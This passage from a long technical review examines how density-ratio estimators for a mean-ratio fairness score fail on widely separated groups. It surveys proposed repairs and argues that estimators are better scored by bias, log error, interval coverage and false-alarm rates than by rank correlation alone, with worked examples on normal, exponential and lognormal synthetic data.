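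The better choice depends on the number of observations per feature, the mean shift and the kind of error that matters.

- With many observations per feature, the KL fit is better, because its formula is correct and it has enough data to use it.
- With few observations and almost no penalty, the spectral method is better at both shifts that Bach plots, m = 1 and m ≈ 0.32.
- With the best penalty for each method, the result at m = 1 depends on the criterion. If an error that multiplies every ratio by the same constant doesn't count, the KL fit wins over the whole range examined, down to two observations per feature. If such errors do count, the spectral method wins when observations are few.
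- With the best penalties and m ≈ 0.32, the spectral method wins on both criteria when observations are few. For equal groups and errors that exclude a constant factor, Bach's approximation for small shifts puts the boundary at 6/m² observations per feature in each group, which is 60 here.

The criterion that counts constant factors is the relevant one for fairness scores, because doubling every ratio doubles the mean ratio. But Bach's results come from a limit with many features, and his comparisons stop at m = 1, so they don't establish which method would do better with one feature and a mean shift of 3.9.

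Bach also points out that a much simpler estimator, the difference between the two sample means, usually beats both. In the synthetic data it estimates m with a standard error of 0.06. Putting that estimate into the formula (1 + exp(m²))/2 typically gives a score within a factor of about 1.6 of the population value at m = 3.9, and the method needs no points near 2m. An auditor could use it only if they knew that both curves were normal with equal spread, so it is of little use for real predictions. But it does show that the 1,000 points contain enough information for a rough estimate of even the largest score. The general problem is so hard because the auditor doesn't know the shape of the curves.

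### Intermediate distributions

Several groups have tried to repair density-ratio estimation for distant distributions. Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to break one large gap into small ones. They create intermediate datasets between the two groups, which they call waymarks, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios:

p₁/p₀ = (p₁/w₃) × (w₃/w₂) × (w₂/w₁) × (w₁/p₀)

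Rhodes and colleagues make a waymark by pairing points from the two groups at random and combining each pair as √(1 − α²) times one point plus α times the other. For the synthetic groups at m = 3.9, applying α values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to the privileged point would produce normal curves centred on 0.98, 1.95 and 2.93, all with a standard deviation of 1. Each classifier then compares two sets of points whose means differ by about 1, so both sets have plenty of points in the same region. The four classifiers' log ratios add up to the log ratio required. In the example with the extremely narrow normal curve, this method recovered almost exactly the correct answer from the same 10,000 samples. The user has to choose the number and spacing of the waymarks, and Rhodes and colleagues chose theirs by trying different settings.

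All three of them later helped to write *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), which identifies a weakness in the method. Each classifier learns from two neighbouring datasets, but the final ratio requires its output at points from the original groups, which may be far from those datasets. Srivastava, Han and colleagues placed three waymarks between normal curves centred on −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. All four classifiers were accurate on their own training data but inaccurate on the two original groups, and the product of their estimates was inaccurate there too.

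### Multi-class classifiers

Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to distinguish the two groups and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. The classifier gives each class a score, and the estimated log ratio is the privileged group's score minus the unprivileged group's score. A single auxiliary distribution can be enough. In one dimension, they used a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, which supplies training points between the groups and far beyond them.

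The table gives four methods' estimates of the KL divergence, in nats, between normal curves with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.15. One mean was 2 and the other was −1 or −2. The estimates use 100,000 samples.

| Method | Means −1 and 2 | Means −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 200.27 | 355.82 |
| Ordinary two-class classifier | 21.74 | 20.22 |
| Intermediate distributions | 136.05 | 208.11 |
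| Shared feature map | 14.87 | 14.22 |
| Multi-class classifier | 203.32 | 360.35 |

The ordinary classifier gave nearly the same answer for both problems, although one true value is 1.8 times the other. The multi-class method was within 2 per cent of the true value both times, and samples of 1,000 or 10,000 gave similar results. The method's scores were quadratic functions of x, which is the right shape for two normal curves of unequal spread. It also did well on several distributions for which a quadratic was the wrong shape, but in one 40-dimensional test it estimated a mutual information of 100 nats as 120. Srivastava and colleagues warn that they have no bounds on the error and that the choice of auxiliary distribution matters a great deal.

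These problems are far harder than any of the synthetic fairness datasets. But an estimate that is excellent for a KL divergence may be useless for a mean ratio. If the true average log ratio is 200 nats and the estimate is 3 nats too high, the error is only 1.5 per cent, but the geometric mean of the estimated ratios is about 20 times too high.

### Shared feature maps

Choi and colleagues address the problem by transforming the data before training the classifier. They pool the two samples and train a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to turn the pooled data into a standard normal distribution. The transformation multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels in their ratio. In their two-dimensional example, a flow trained in advance gave the most accurate ratios. When they trained the flow only to help the classifier, the transformed points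 kept much of their original shape and the ratios were poor.

Srivastava and colleagues object that an invertible map can't bring two distributions closer in the sense that matters, and the feature map came last in their one-dimensional tests. The objection holds for the synthetic fairness data. With one feature, an invertible, continuous map can only stretch, squeeze or reverse the number line. The overlap and the KL divergence stay the same, and the same points fall on the wrong side of the transformed midpoint. The log ratio would usually no longer be a straight line in the new feature, so plain logistic regression would no longer have the correct formula. A map might still help a flexible classifier to train, which may explain the good result in two dimensions.

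### Path-based scores

The most recent approach in this line replaces a few intermediate distributions with a continuous path. Let p_t be the density at time t, with the unprivileged curve at t = 0 and the privileged curve at t = 1. The time score is the rate at which log p_t(x) changes with t. Adding it up over the whole path gives the log ratio:

log [p₁(x)/p₀(x)] = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt

For the synthetic data, one simple path is a normal curve whose mean moves steadily from 0 to m. Its time score is m(x − mt), and the integral of that score along the path is mx − m²/2, the exact log ratio. At m = 3.9 and x = 7, the score falls from 27.3 to 12.1 along the path and averages 19.7. With real data the time score is unknown, so a neural network has to learn it.

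Earlier methods learned the time score slowly because training required differentiating the network twice. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) avoids this. If the endpoint of a path is fixed at one data point, the time score has a simple formula, and a network trained to predict the formula's values learns the overall time score. Yu, Klami and colleagues also prove an error bound that shrinks with more samples and more steps along the path.

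One of Yu and colleagues' tests closely resembles the hardest synthetic fairness dataset. Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and their means differ by 4 in each. For the same number of training steps, the new methods were consistently more accurate than the older time-score method, and each step took about 5 milliseconds instead of 15. But they measured the squared error of the log ratio, so their result doesn't show how accurate an average of the ratios would be.

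### Would the repairs help a fairness audit?

The papers that propose these four repairs test them on problems such as estimating mutual information, modelling images and adapting a model to new data, not on fairness measures. The 2025 fairness study included none of them. An auditor could apply any of the four, since they need only samples from both groups. In contrast, the new method in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (Liu, 2026) needs samples from one distribution and a formula related to the density of the other, and an auditor doesn't have that formula.

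The repairs could reduce errors in the ratios, such as those of the polynomial core, but they could not make up for missing points. Even if a repair made every ratio exact, averaging the ratios over 500 privileged points at m = 3.9 would still typically give about a quarter of the population value.

### Measures that stay bounded

The exponential growth comes from averaging the ratio, so bounded measures avoid it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, for example, is a difference between two shares. At m = 3.9, with 500 points per group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.01 at the crossing point. The distance is also unaffected by errors in a classifier's slope because it is computed without a classifier.

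Normalised mutual information uses a core classifier, but small errors in the classifier's slope hardly affect the score. At m = 3.9, a slope that is 10 per cent too steep changes the expected score by less than 0.001, against a true value of 0.90. The true slope gives the lowest possible log loss, so a small error in either direction barely raises the loss. Even with the exact probabilities, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.016 across samples of 1,000 points.

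Kitazawa (2024), in *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation*, compared bounded and unbounded measures more generally. A large class of KL divergence estimators needs a sample size that grows at least as fast as the exponential of the true value. In the synthetic data that exponential is exp(m²/2), or about 2,000 at m = 3.9. The mean ratio's requirement, exp(m²), is the square of that. The α-divergences with α between 0 and 1 have a fixed maximum and no such requirement, and Kitazawa found that training a neural network with a loss based on them was stable and efficient.

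However, the bounded loss did not make the estimated ratios significantly more accurate. Their error rose sharply with the KL divergence of the data under both kinds of loss, and Kitazawa concludes that their accuracy depends mainly on how far apart the distributions are. Switching to a bounded loss while still averaging the ratios would therefore not fix the mean-ratio measure, because the reported score itself has to be bounded.

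A bounded score becomes less sensitive near its maximum. Between m = 3.8 and m = 3.9, the exact Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance rises by only 0.006. That is less than the standard error of an estimate from 500 points per group, so an auditor could not reliably tell which dataset is worse.

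## How should an estimate be scored against the truth?

Almajed and colleagues judged each core classifier by one score, the Spearman correlation between its estimates and the true values. This measures whether an estimator puts the datasets in the right order, which is enough for an engineer picking the fairest of 22 models. A regulator comparing an estimate with a fixed limit also needs to know whether the estimate is close to the true value, which Spearman correlation doesn't measure.

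### What a ranking leaves out

Spearman correlation measures only whether the estimates are in the same order as the true values, so an estimator that multiplied every true value by 1,000 would still have a correlation of 1.00. Clipping can cause errors this large without changing the order. With a cap of 0.99, a perfectly accurate classifier's average score is correct at a mean shift of 1, but 133 times too low at a shift of 3 and 48,000 times too low at 3.9. The clipped scores still rise with the mean shift, so their Spearman correlation with the true values is 1.00.

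Using ranks makes sense for these data because the true values in the last band run from 4,052 to 2.02 million, so a Pearson correlation would depend almost entirely on the last few datasets. The problem is that the 2025 study used only rank-based scores.

### A baseline that estimates no density ratio

Simply subtracting the unprivileged group's average from the privileged group's would have done as well as the best core classifier. With 500 points in each group, this difference estimates the mean shift with a standard error of 0.063.

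Its expected Spearman correlation is easy to calculate. If every dataset has fresh points, the method puts two neighbouring datasets in the wrong order 13.2 per cent of the time. For datasets two steps apart the figure is 1.27 per cent, and for three steps it is 0.04 per cent. Each misordered pair adds twice the gap between its true ranks to the sum of squared rank differences. A band of ten datasets has nine pairs one step apart, eight pairs two steps apart and seven pairs three steps apart, so the expected sum is

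2 × (9 × 1 × 0.132 + 8 × 2 × 0.0127 + 7 × 3 × 0.0004) = 2.8

and the expected correlation is 1 − 6 × 2.8/990 = 0.98. It is the same in every band, because the error of the difference does not depend on m. If the researchers reused the same unprivileged points throughout, it would be 0.99.

Logistic regression, the best of the five cores, had correlations of 0.98, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96 in the four bands. The 40 datasets differ systematically only in m, so any quantity that rises with m will rank them well. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that an estimator has learned the density ratio. A test of density-ratio estimators should include the difference in means as a baseline, to show how much of the score comes from the ratio.

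### How much can ten ranks show?

Each correlation in the study comes from ten datasets, and the researchers drew each dataset once. The usual way to find the margin of error of a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a nearly constant standard error. For Spearman correlation that standard error is about √(1.06/(n − 3)), or 0.39 for ten datasets. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval. The table does this for three of the cores in the last band.

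| Core classifier | Correlation with the true values | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 1.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.85 | 1.26 | 0.46 to 0.97 |
| Polynomial kernel | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.75 to 0.50 |

The intervals are approximate because the formula assumes a random sample of datasets, whereas the researchers fixed the mean shifts in advance. They still indicate that the polynomial kernel's failure is real, but the gap between 0.96 and 0.85 may be due to chance. Two cores that score the same datasets can share some of their errors, which can make the comparison between them more precise. Williams's test accounts for this by using the correlation between the two cores' scores, which is 0.82. Under this test, two equally good cores would show a gap at least this large about 11 per cent of the time.

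The remedy is to repeat the experiment. If a core's correlation varies by about 0.1 from one set of draws to the next, 100 repetitions would give its average a standard error of 0.01. This is the Monte Carlo standard error, the uncertainty due to running a finite number of repetitions. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a guide to such experiments, reviewed one volume of *Statistics in Medicine* and found 93 simulation studies that did not mention it. In more careful studies, researchers choose the number of repetitions to suit the precision they need. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, a study of methods for comparing medical treatments, used 5,000 datasets per scenario to keep the Monte Carlo standard error of its main result at 0.007 or less.

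### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Repeated draws also make it possible to score the size of an estimate. Suppose a tester draws R datasets with the same mean shift, so that the true value T is the same for all of them. If the estimates are t₁ to t_R and their average is t̄, the standard scores are

- bias = t̄ − T
- variance = (1/R) Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²
- mean squared error = (1/R) Σ (tᵢ − T)² = bias² + variance

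Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many datasets, and variance measures how much the estimate changes from one dataset to the next. Methods that report a margin of error can also be scored on interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. This should be about 95 per cent for 95 per cent intervals.

The table shows an invented example with a mean shift of 1 and a true mean ratio of 1.86. Both methods estimate this ratio from the same five datasets.

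| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 1.60, 1.62, 1.65, 1.68, 1.70 | 1.50, 1.70, 1.86, 1.94, 2.30 |
| Average | 1.65 | 1.86 |
| Bias | −0.21 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.001 | 0.071 |
| Mean squared error | 0.045 | 0.071 |
| Reported margin of error | ±0.10 | ±0.40 |
| Intervals that contain 1.86 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Method A has the smaller mean squared error, although all its estimates are too low and none of its intervals contains the true value. With more data, method B's variance would shrink and its mean squared error would fall below that of A, whose bias might never go away. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* recommends considering such scores together, since someone who ignored bias could prefer a method simply because it has no variance. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test*, a simulation study of diagnostic tests,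 scores methods mainly by bias and uses mean squared error and the spread of the estimates to choose between equally biased methods.

### Errors on a log scale

Plain errors work badly for the mean ratio because its true values cover such a wide range. At m = 3.9, an estimate that is only 1 per cent too high is wrong by about 20,000, which is five times the entire true value at m = 3. An average of squared errors over the 40 datasets would therefore mostly measure performance on the last few. A better score for ratios is the log error,

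log₁₀(t/T)

which is 0 for an exact estimate, 1 for an estimate ten times too high and −1 for one ten times too low. Doubling and halving the true value count equally, as errors of 0.30 and −0.30. In the clipping example, the log error is 0 at m = 1 and −4.7 at m = 3.9.

The log scale also avoids a problem with estimating bias from repeated draws. Averaging the exact density ratios over the sample gives an unbiased estimate, but at m = 3.9 its standard error is about 90 times the true value. Even after 1,000 repetitions, the Monte Carlo standard error of the bias would be almost three times the true value. The tester would probably find a large negative bias that doesn't exist, because the repetitions would not include the rare, enormous estimates that balance the low ones.

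Log errors are much more stable, but they show a downward bias for a method that is unbiased on the plain scale. The estimate from a typical sample is a little more than a quarter of the true value, which is a log error of about −0.6. The log scale is more relevant to an auditor, who has only one dataset and wants to know how far off a typical estimate is.

### Distance from the truth in fairness studies

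Other researchers have scored fairness estimates by their distance from known values. An early example, *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018), examined groups defined by several attributes at once, such as race, gender and nationality. These groups can be tiny. The researchers counted five people in the smallest combination of those three attributes in Adult, a US census dataset.

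The researchers made semi-synthetic versions of Adult and of COMPAS, a dataset about a system that predicts reoffending. They kept the real number of people in each group but drew each person's risk score from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that depended on the group. Anyone with a score above 2.5 was labelled "high risk", so each group's true high-risk rate can be calculated from its curve. For example, the rate is 15.9 per cent for a group with a mean of 1.5 and 2.3 per cent for a group with a mean of 0.5.

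One of the two measures used by Foulds and colleagues, differential fairness, is the largest log ratio between any two groups' chances of the same outcome. For the two groups above, it is ln(15.9/2.3), or about 1.9. Simple counting was sometimes accurate and sometimes far from the true value. Bayesian models, which combine the data with prior assumptions and can borrow information from related groups, generally came closer. A hierarchical logistic regression and an average of all the models did best overall. Foulds and colleagues plotted these comparisons for two datasets, but the plots don't show how much the results would vary between draws.

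The paper gives figures for a related test on the real data, which estimated differential fairness from 1 per cent of the records. The reference value was the median of all the models' estimates from samples as large as the full dataset. This median is a consensus and not a known truth, so it would hide any error the models share.

| Method | Average error, Adult | Average error, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
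| Counting | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Bayesian naive Bayes | 1.614 | 2.083 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Bayesian hierarchical logistic regression | 0.341 | 0.393 |

Differential fairness is already a logarithm, so these are log errors, using natural logarithms instead of base 10. An error of 2.105 means that the largest ratio between groups is wrong by a factor of about 8, and an error of 0.341 means a factor of 1.4. Foulds and colleagues also convert the US four-fifths rule for employment into this measure, which gives a limit of 0.2231. On the Adult sample, the error from counting was more than nine times this limit. Even the best method had an average error larger than the limit, so it could not be used to tell reliably whether a model with a value near 0.22 complied.

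### Errors that more data would not remove

Sometimes the data are unrepresentative. If a hospital dataset came mostly from cities, for example, a larger sample would reproduce the same distortion. In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?* (2025), De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues measured the effect by generating data from mixtures of normal curves and varying how strongly the labelled part differed from the whole population. They made 315 datasets of 25,000 points each for every combination of dimension and number of curves.

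The researchers estimated three gaps between groups, including the difference in true positive rates, and scored each method by its mean absolute error. The true value was the gap in the unlabelled data, which they could compute because they had generated those labels too. In the most distorted datasets, the standard estimates had errors of 0.25 to 0.4, which are very large for a difference between two rates, since it can't exceed 1. The researchers' correction weights each labelled point by an estimated density ratio, and its errors rose only slightly as the distortion increased.

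The study also ran the correction with the curves' true parameters instead of estimated ones. The errors were only slightly lower, so most of the remaining error did not come from estimating the parameters. But the correction had favourable conditions, because its formula matched the curves that generated the data and the researchers gave it the right number of curves. The same comparison between true and estimated values would be useful for the mean ratio. At m = 3.9, exact ratios already give a typical log error of −0.6, and only the error beyond that would come from the classifier.

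*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) randomly draws 1,000 true distributions over three yes-or-no variables and compares estimated with true fairness in 25,000 scenarios. It also plots the whole spread of errors, so a few very bad estimates would be visible even if they barely changed the average.

### A perfect ranking with large errors

A medical study that used synthetic data as a test set also showed the difference between ranking and size. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, wanted to know how well a COVID-19 classifier for chest scans worked for patients of different sexes and ages. Real test sets often have too few images of the smallest groups, so the researchers trained an image generator to produce scans for a given sex, age and diagnosis.

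The reference, or oracle, was a test set of 71,037 real images. It was compared with a smaller real set of 16,761 images, like one an auditor might have, and with synthetic cohorts as large as the oracle. The performance measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the predicted and actual diagnoses.

| | Small real test set | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the oracle's ranking of groups | 0.61 | 1.00 |
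| Average MCC error, groups with fewer than 1,500 real test images | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| Average MCC error, groups with 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

Estimates from the synthetic images ranked the groups perfectly, but in the larger groups their errors were about two and a half times as large as those from the small real test set. Rank correlations alone would make the synthetic images look better for every purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the synthetic images to find the groups that need attention, then estimating the size of the problem from whichever source is more accurate for a group of that size.

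The ranking covers only seven groups, and the oracle is a large sample, not an exact value. The oracle also overlaps with the generator's training data. The researchers trained the generator on one set of real images, then pooled that set with another and put about 80 per cent of the patients into the oracle. The overlap probably makes the synthetic images look more accurate than they would be for a new hospital.

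### False alarms and power

Some audits only test whether there is any disparity. A method used for this can be scored by its false-alarm rate, the share of fair datasets in which it reports a disparity, and its power, the share of unfair datasets in which it does. Both rates matter in practice. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites evidence that auditors who ignore estimation error both mistake random variation for bias and overlook small but real disparities in large groups.

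*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) measured these rates for methods that search for groups in which a model performs worse. The simulated model graded essays from 1 to 4, and its errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. Each essay had five yes-or-no attributes. In the unfair datasets, one attribute shifted the average error by a fixed amount, and the other four had no effect. The study used 1,000 datasets for each combination of sample size and shift.

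FairTree comes in two versions. The fluctuation test sorts the essays by an attribute, adds up the errors in that order and reports a disparity if the running total moves too far from its expected path. The permutation test shuffles the group labels 5,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Debelak compared both with SliceLine, an existing search program, at its default sensitivity and at a higher one. The table gives the share of datasets in which each method reported a disparity, using the higher sensitivity for SliceLine.

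| Essays | Shift in average error | Fluctuation test | Permutation test | SliceLine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 (fair) | 2.0% | 4.4% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 74.6% | 17.6% | 96.7% |
| 500 | 0 (fair) | 3.1% | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 93.5% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 100% | 87.8% | 95.8% |

A method's power is meaningful only alongside its false-alarm rate. With 100 essays, SliceLine found a shift of 0.4 in 96.7 per cent of datasets, but it also reported a disparity in 94.3 per cent of the fair ones. At its default sensitivity, it raised no false alarms but also found no real disparities.

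The fluctuation test was clearly the best of the three. It was slightly conservative, with false-alarm rates below the intended 5 per cent by more than chance would explain. It was also less effective when the affected group was small. With 500 essays and a shift of 0.25, it detected the disparity 99.9 per cent of the time when the groups were the same size, but only 31.5 per cent of the time when the affected group had 50 essays.

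Debelak also checked whether a method identified the right attribute as the source of a disparity. For 500 essays and a shift of 0.1, the permutation test reported a disparity in 6.8 per cent of datasets and identified the right attribute in 24 per cent of those reports, little better than choosing at random among five. The fluctuation test identified the right one 89 per cent of the time.

The two-group synthetic data would suit the same kind of test, but the 2025 study has only one dataset with m = 0, and estimating a false-alarm rate requires many. The difference in means can again serve as a baseline. Suppose an auditor reports a disparity whenever the two averages differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. With 500 points per group, that threshold is 0.124, and the expected rates are as follows.

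| Mean shift | Share of datasets in which the auditor reports a disparity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 99.7% |

A density-ratio estimator would have to do better than this to justify its extra complexity on these data. Detection is hardest at the start of the range, while estimating the mean ratio is hardest at the end.

### Do the intervals contain the truth?

An estimate with a margin of error is more useful than a single number if the margin is accurate. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, tested several ways of calculating the margin. All use the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by redrawing from the original data and measures how much the estimate changes between them.

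The intervals were for the coefficients of three sensitive attributes in a regression that limits those attributes' influence, not for a fairness score. An interval far from zero suggests that the attribute still affects the predictions. The researchers used samples of 50 to 500 people, three limits on unfairness and three levels of correlation between the sensitive attributes and the other inputs, with 50 datasets for each combination. They counted how often a 95 per cent interval contained the value that the estimate would approach with unlimited data. They also compared the interval's length with the length of a reference interval from 100 new samples.

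| Method | Coverage, linear regression | Length compared with the reference | Coverage, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric bootstrap (redraws people) | 0.89–0.94 | About the same | 0.94–0.96 |
| Double bootstrap (redraws from each redrawn dataset to correct for bias) | Higher, up to 0.97 | About 60% longer | 0.90–0.93 |
| Residual bootstrap (redraws prediction errors) | 1.00 | About 20 times as long | Not applicable |

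The residual bootstrap's intervals have perfect coverage but are too long to be informative, so coverage has to be judged together with length. The ranking of the other two methods reverses between linear and logistic regression, so testing on only one kind of model would have led to the wrong choice for the other.

Detecting small differences in coverage takes many repetitions. *Model-based standardization using multiple imputation*, another medical simulation study, gives a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.69 percentage points for a true coverage of 95 per cent with 1,000 datasets. The same formula gives 3.1 points with 50 datasets. Panero and colleagues averaged over nine combinations at each sample size, which reduces the error to about 1 point. A coverage of 0.97 could therefore differ from the 0.95 target by chance, but 0.89 is clearly too low.

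The coverage of intervals also depends on whether the assumptions behind the estimate hold. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026), coverage was close to 95 per cent when the method's assumptions held and fell well below that when the simulated data violated one of them more severely.

At large mean shifts, a bootstrap interval for the mean ratio would fail even with exact density ratios. The bootstrap can only redraw points already in the sample, and at m = 3.9 the points that determine the population value are nearly always missing, so the interval would usually lie entirely below the true value. A coverage test would reveal this failure, but a rank correlation might still be close to 1.

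### Which score suits which use?

For choosing between models, rank correlation is a reasonable score if the tester repeats the draws and reports the correlation's standard error. The share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order is easier to interpret, since it estimates how often an engineer would pick the less fair of two models. The tester should also report how far apart the misordered models are, because confusing mean shifts of 1.0 and 1.1 does little harm, but confusing 1 and 3 could lead someone to deploy a much less fair model.

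An estimate used to check a legal threshold must be accurate near that threshold, so a good score is the share of wrong pass-or-fail decisions there. Suppose the limit on the mean ratio is 1.25, the reciprocal of four-fifths. Among the 40 synthetic datasets, those with mean shifts up to 0.6 should pass and those with shifts of 0.7 or more should fail. An estimator that was 15 per cent too low on every dataset would rank all 40 correctly but wrongly pass the datasets at 0.7 and 0.8, whose true values are 1.32 and 1.45. With 500 points per group, even an auditor with exact density ratios would wrongly fail about 10 per cent of datasets at 0.6 and wrongly pass about 3 per cent of those at 0.7. Bias and coverage near the limit help to explain such mistakes. Accuracy at a mean shift of 3.9 is irrelevant, because any sensible estimate there is far above 1.25.

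To compare how well methods detect any disparity, the tester should fix the false-alarm rate on many datasets with m = 0 and then compare power at small shifts. An auditor with real data can imitate the fair case by shuffling the group labels, as the permutation test does. The measured power applies only to the kind of disparity in the test data. The difference in means detects a shift of 0.2 nearly nine times out of ten. But if men and women had the same average prediction and very different spreads, it would report a disparity only about 5 per cent of the time, no matter how many customers the insurer had.

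## Do results on two normal curves hold for other data?

The results hold only in part, because the synthetic test favours logistic regression, whose formula is exactly right for two normal curves of equal spread. On data of another shape, its correlation of at least 0.96 with the true values could drop, and a core that did badly could improve. Researchers can check this and still have exact true values, because formulas for those values also exist for several less convenient kinds of data.

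### Unequal spreads

Keep the unprivileged curve at N(0, 1) but give the privileged curve a variance of s². The logarithm of the density ratio becomes

log r(x) = (1 − 1/s²)x²/2 + mx/s² − m²/(2s²) − log s

If s = 1, the squared term disappears and the log ratio is a straight line. For any other s, it is a parabola. At m = 1 and s² = 1.5, the ratio has a minimum of 0.30 at x = −2 and rises on both sides, to 0.59 at x = −4 and 121 at x = 4. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log ratio, so it could not learn this ratio even from unlimited data. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 or higher can represent it exactly, although the polynomial kernel did worse than chance on the most separated datasets of the 2025 study.

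The true value changes too. With the wider curve, the average ratio over the privileged group is

∫ p₁²/p₀ dx = exp(m²/(2 − s²)) / (s√(2 − s²))

for s² below 2, and it is infinite from 2 upwards. Squaring the privileged curve halves its variance, to s²/2. Once that reaches 1, the squared curve no longer falls fast enough in the tails to offset the division by the unprivileged curve. The table gives the exact mean ratio for groups of equal size.

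| Privileged variance s² | Same means (m = 0) | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.86 |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 4.77 |
| 1.8 | 1.33 | 124 |
| 1.9 | 1.65 | 25,300 |
| 2 or more | infinite | infinite |

This can happen even when the groups don't look very different. With equal means and s² = 2, the overlap is 0.83 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is only 0.08. In the original design, a mean shift of about 0.42 produces the same overlap and a mean ratio of 1.10. An auditor would also see no sign of the problem in the data. Averaging the exact ratios would typically give a score of about 1.5 with 500 points per group and about 1.8 with 50,000, and the score would keep rising slowly as the sample grew.

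Which group is labeled privileged can determine whether the exact mean ratio is finite. In the earlier example, men's predictions had a standard deviation of $1,000 and women's $5,000, and the exact mean ratio was about 2.3. If the auditor coded women as the privileged group instead, the variance ratio would be 25 and the exact mean ratio would be infinite.

### Thinner and thicker tails

Other shapes make the mean ratio much easier to estimate. Suppose each group follows an exponential curve, which falls steadily from its lower end, and the privileged curve starts m standard deviations higher. The density ratio is then 0 below the privileged group's starting point and exp(m) above it. With groups of equal size, the exact mean ratio is (1 + exp(m))/2.

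| Mean shift | Overlap, normal curves | Overlap, exponential curves | Mean ratio, normal curves | Mean ratio, exponential curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 4,052 | 10.5 |
| 3.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.02 million | 25.2 |

The exponential curves overlap less than the normal ones at every shift, but someone who knew the exact ratios would get a score within about 1 per cent of the true value from most samples of 500 points per group at m = 3.9, because every privileged point has the same ratio. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't make the average hard to estimate. It is hard to estimate with normal curves because their ratio keeps growing in a tail where there are almost no points. Almajed and colleagues changed overlap and the size of the tail ratios together, so their test can't separate the two effects. A core classifier would still have difficulty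 with the exponential data, since it would have to learn a sudden jump.

### Bending the data without changing the truth

A tester can also keep the 40 datasets and their true values but remove the straight line, because an invertible transformation of both groups leaves the density ratio unchanged, as in the feature maps of Choi and colleagues. Taking the exponential of every value is one example. If y = exp(x), the two normal curves become lognormal curves, which have a long upper tail, as medical costs often do. The log ratio changes from mx − m²/2 to

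log r = m log y − m²/2

This is a curve in y, steep near zero and flatter as y increases, but logistic regression on y fits a straight line. The table compares the exact ratios at m = 2 with two such lines. Both lines match the exact ratio where the densities cross. The first also has the correct slope there, and the second also matches at the highest point in the table.

| Original value x | Transformed value y | Exact ratio | Line with the correct slope at the crossing | Line that is correct at y = 54.6 |
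|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 31 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 403 | 38 quadrillion | 403 |

A tester could transform the existing datasets in this way, refit the five core classifiers and compare their scores with the same 40 true values. The sample values would also stay the same, because every point keeps its exact ratio. Any change in a core classifier's score would therefore come from the classifier. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate would not change, because it depends only on the order of the points.

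The transformation makes the ratios much harder to estimate but barely changes the ranking of the datasets. With fresh samples of 500 points per group, the difference in means would misorder neighbouring datasets about 19 per cent of the time at the smallest shifts and 11 per cent at the largest. On the original data, the figure was 13 per cent at every shift size.

Another limit of invertible transformations is that they preserve the whole distribution of the log ratios, as well as their average. *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a related problem. In the privileged group of the synthetic data, the log ratios follow a normal curve with mean m²/2 and variance m² after any invertible transformation, so the rare points that dominate the mean ratio stay just as rare.

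Mixing several distributions removes this limit. Suppose 99 per cent of men have predictions from the women's curve, N(0, 1), and 1 per cent have predictions from N(3, 1). If w is the share of men who are shifted and a is the size of their shift, the average ratio over all men is

1 + w²(exp(a²) − 1) = 1 + 0.0001 × 8,102 = 1.81

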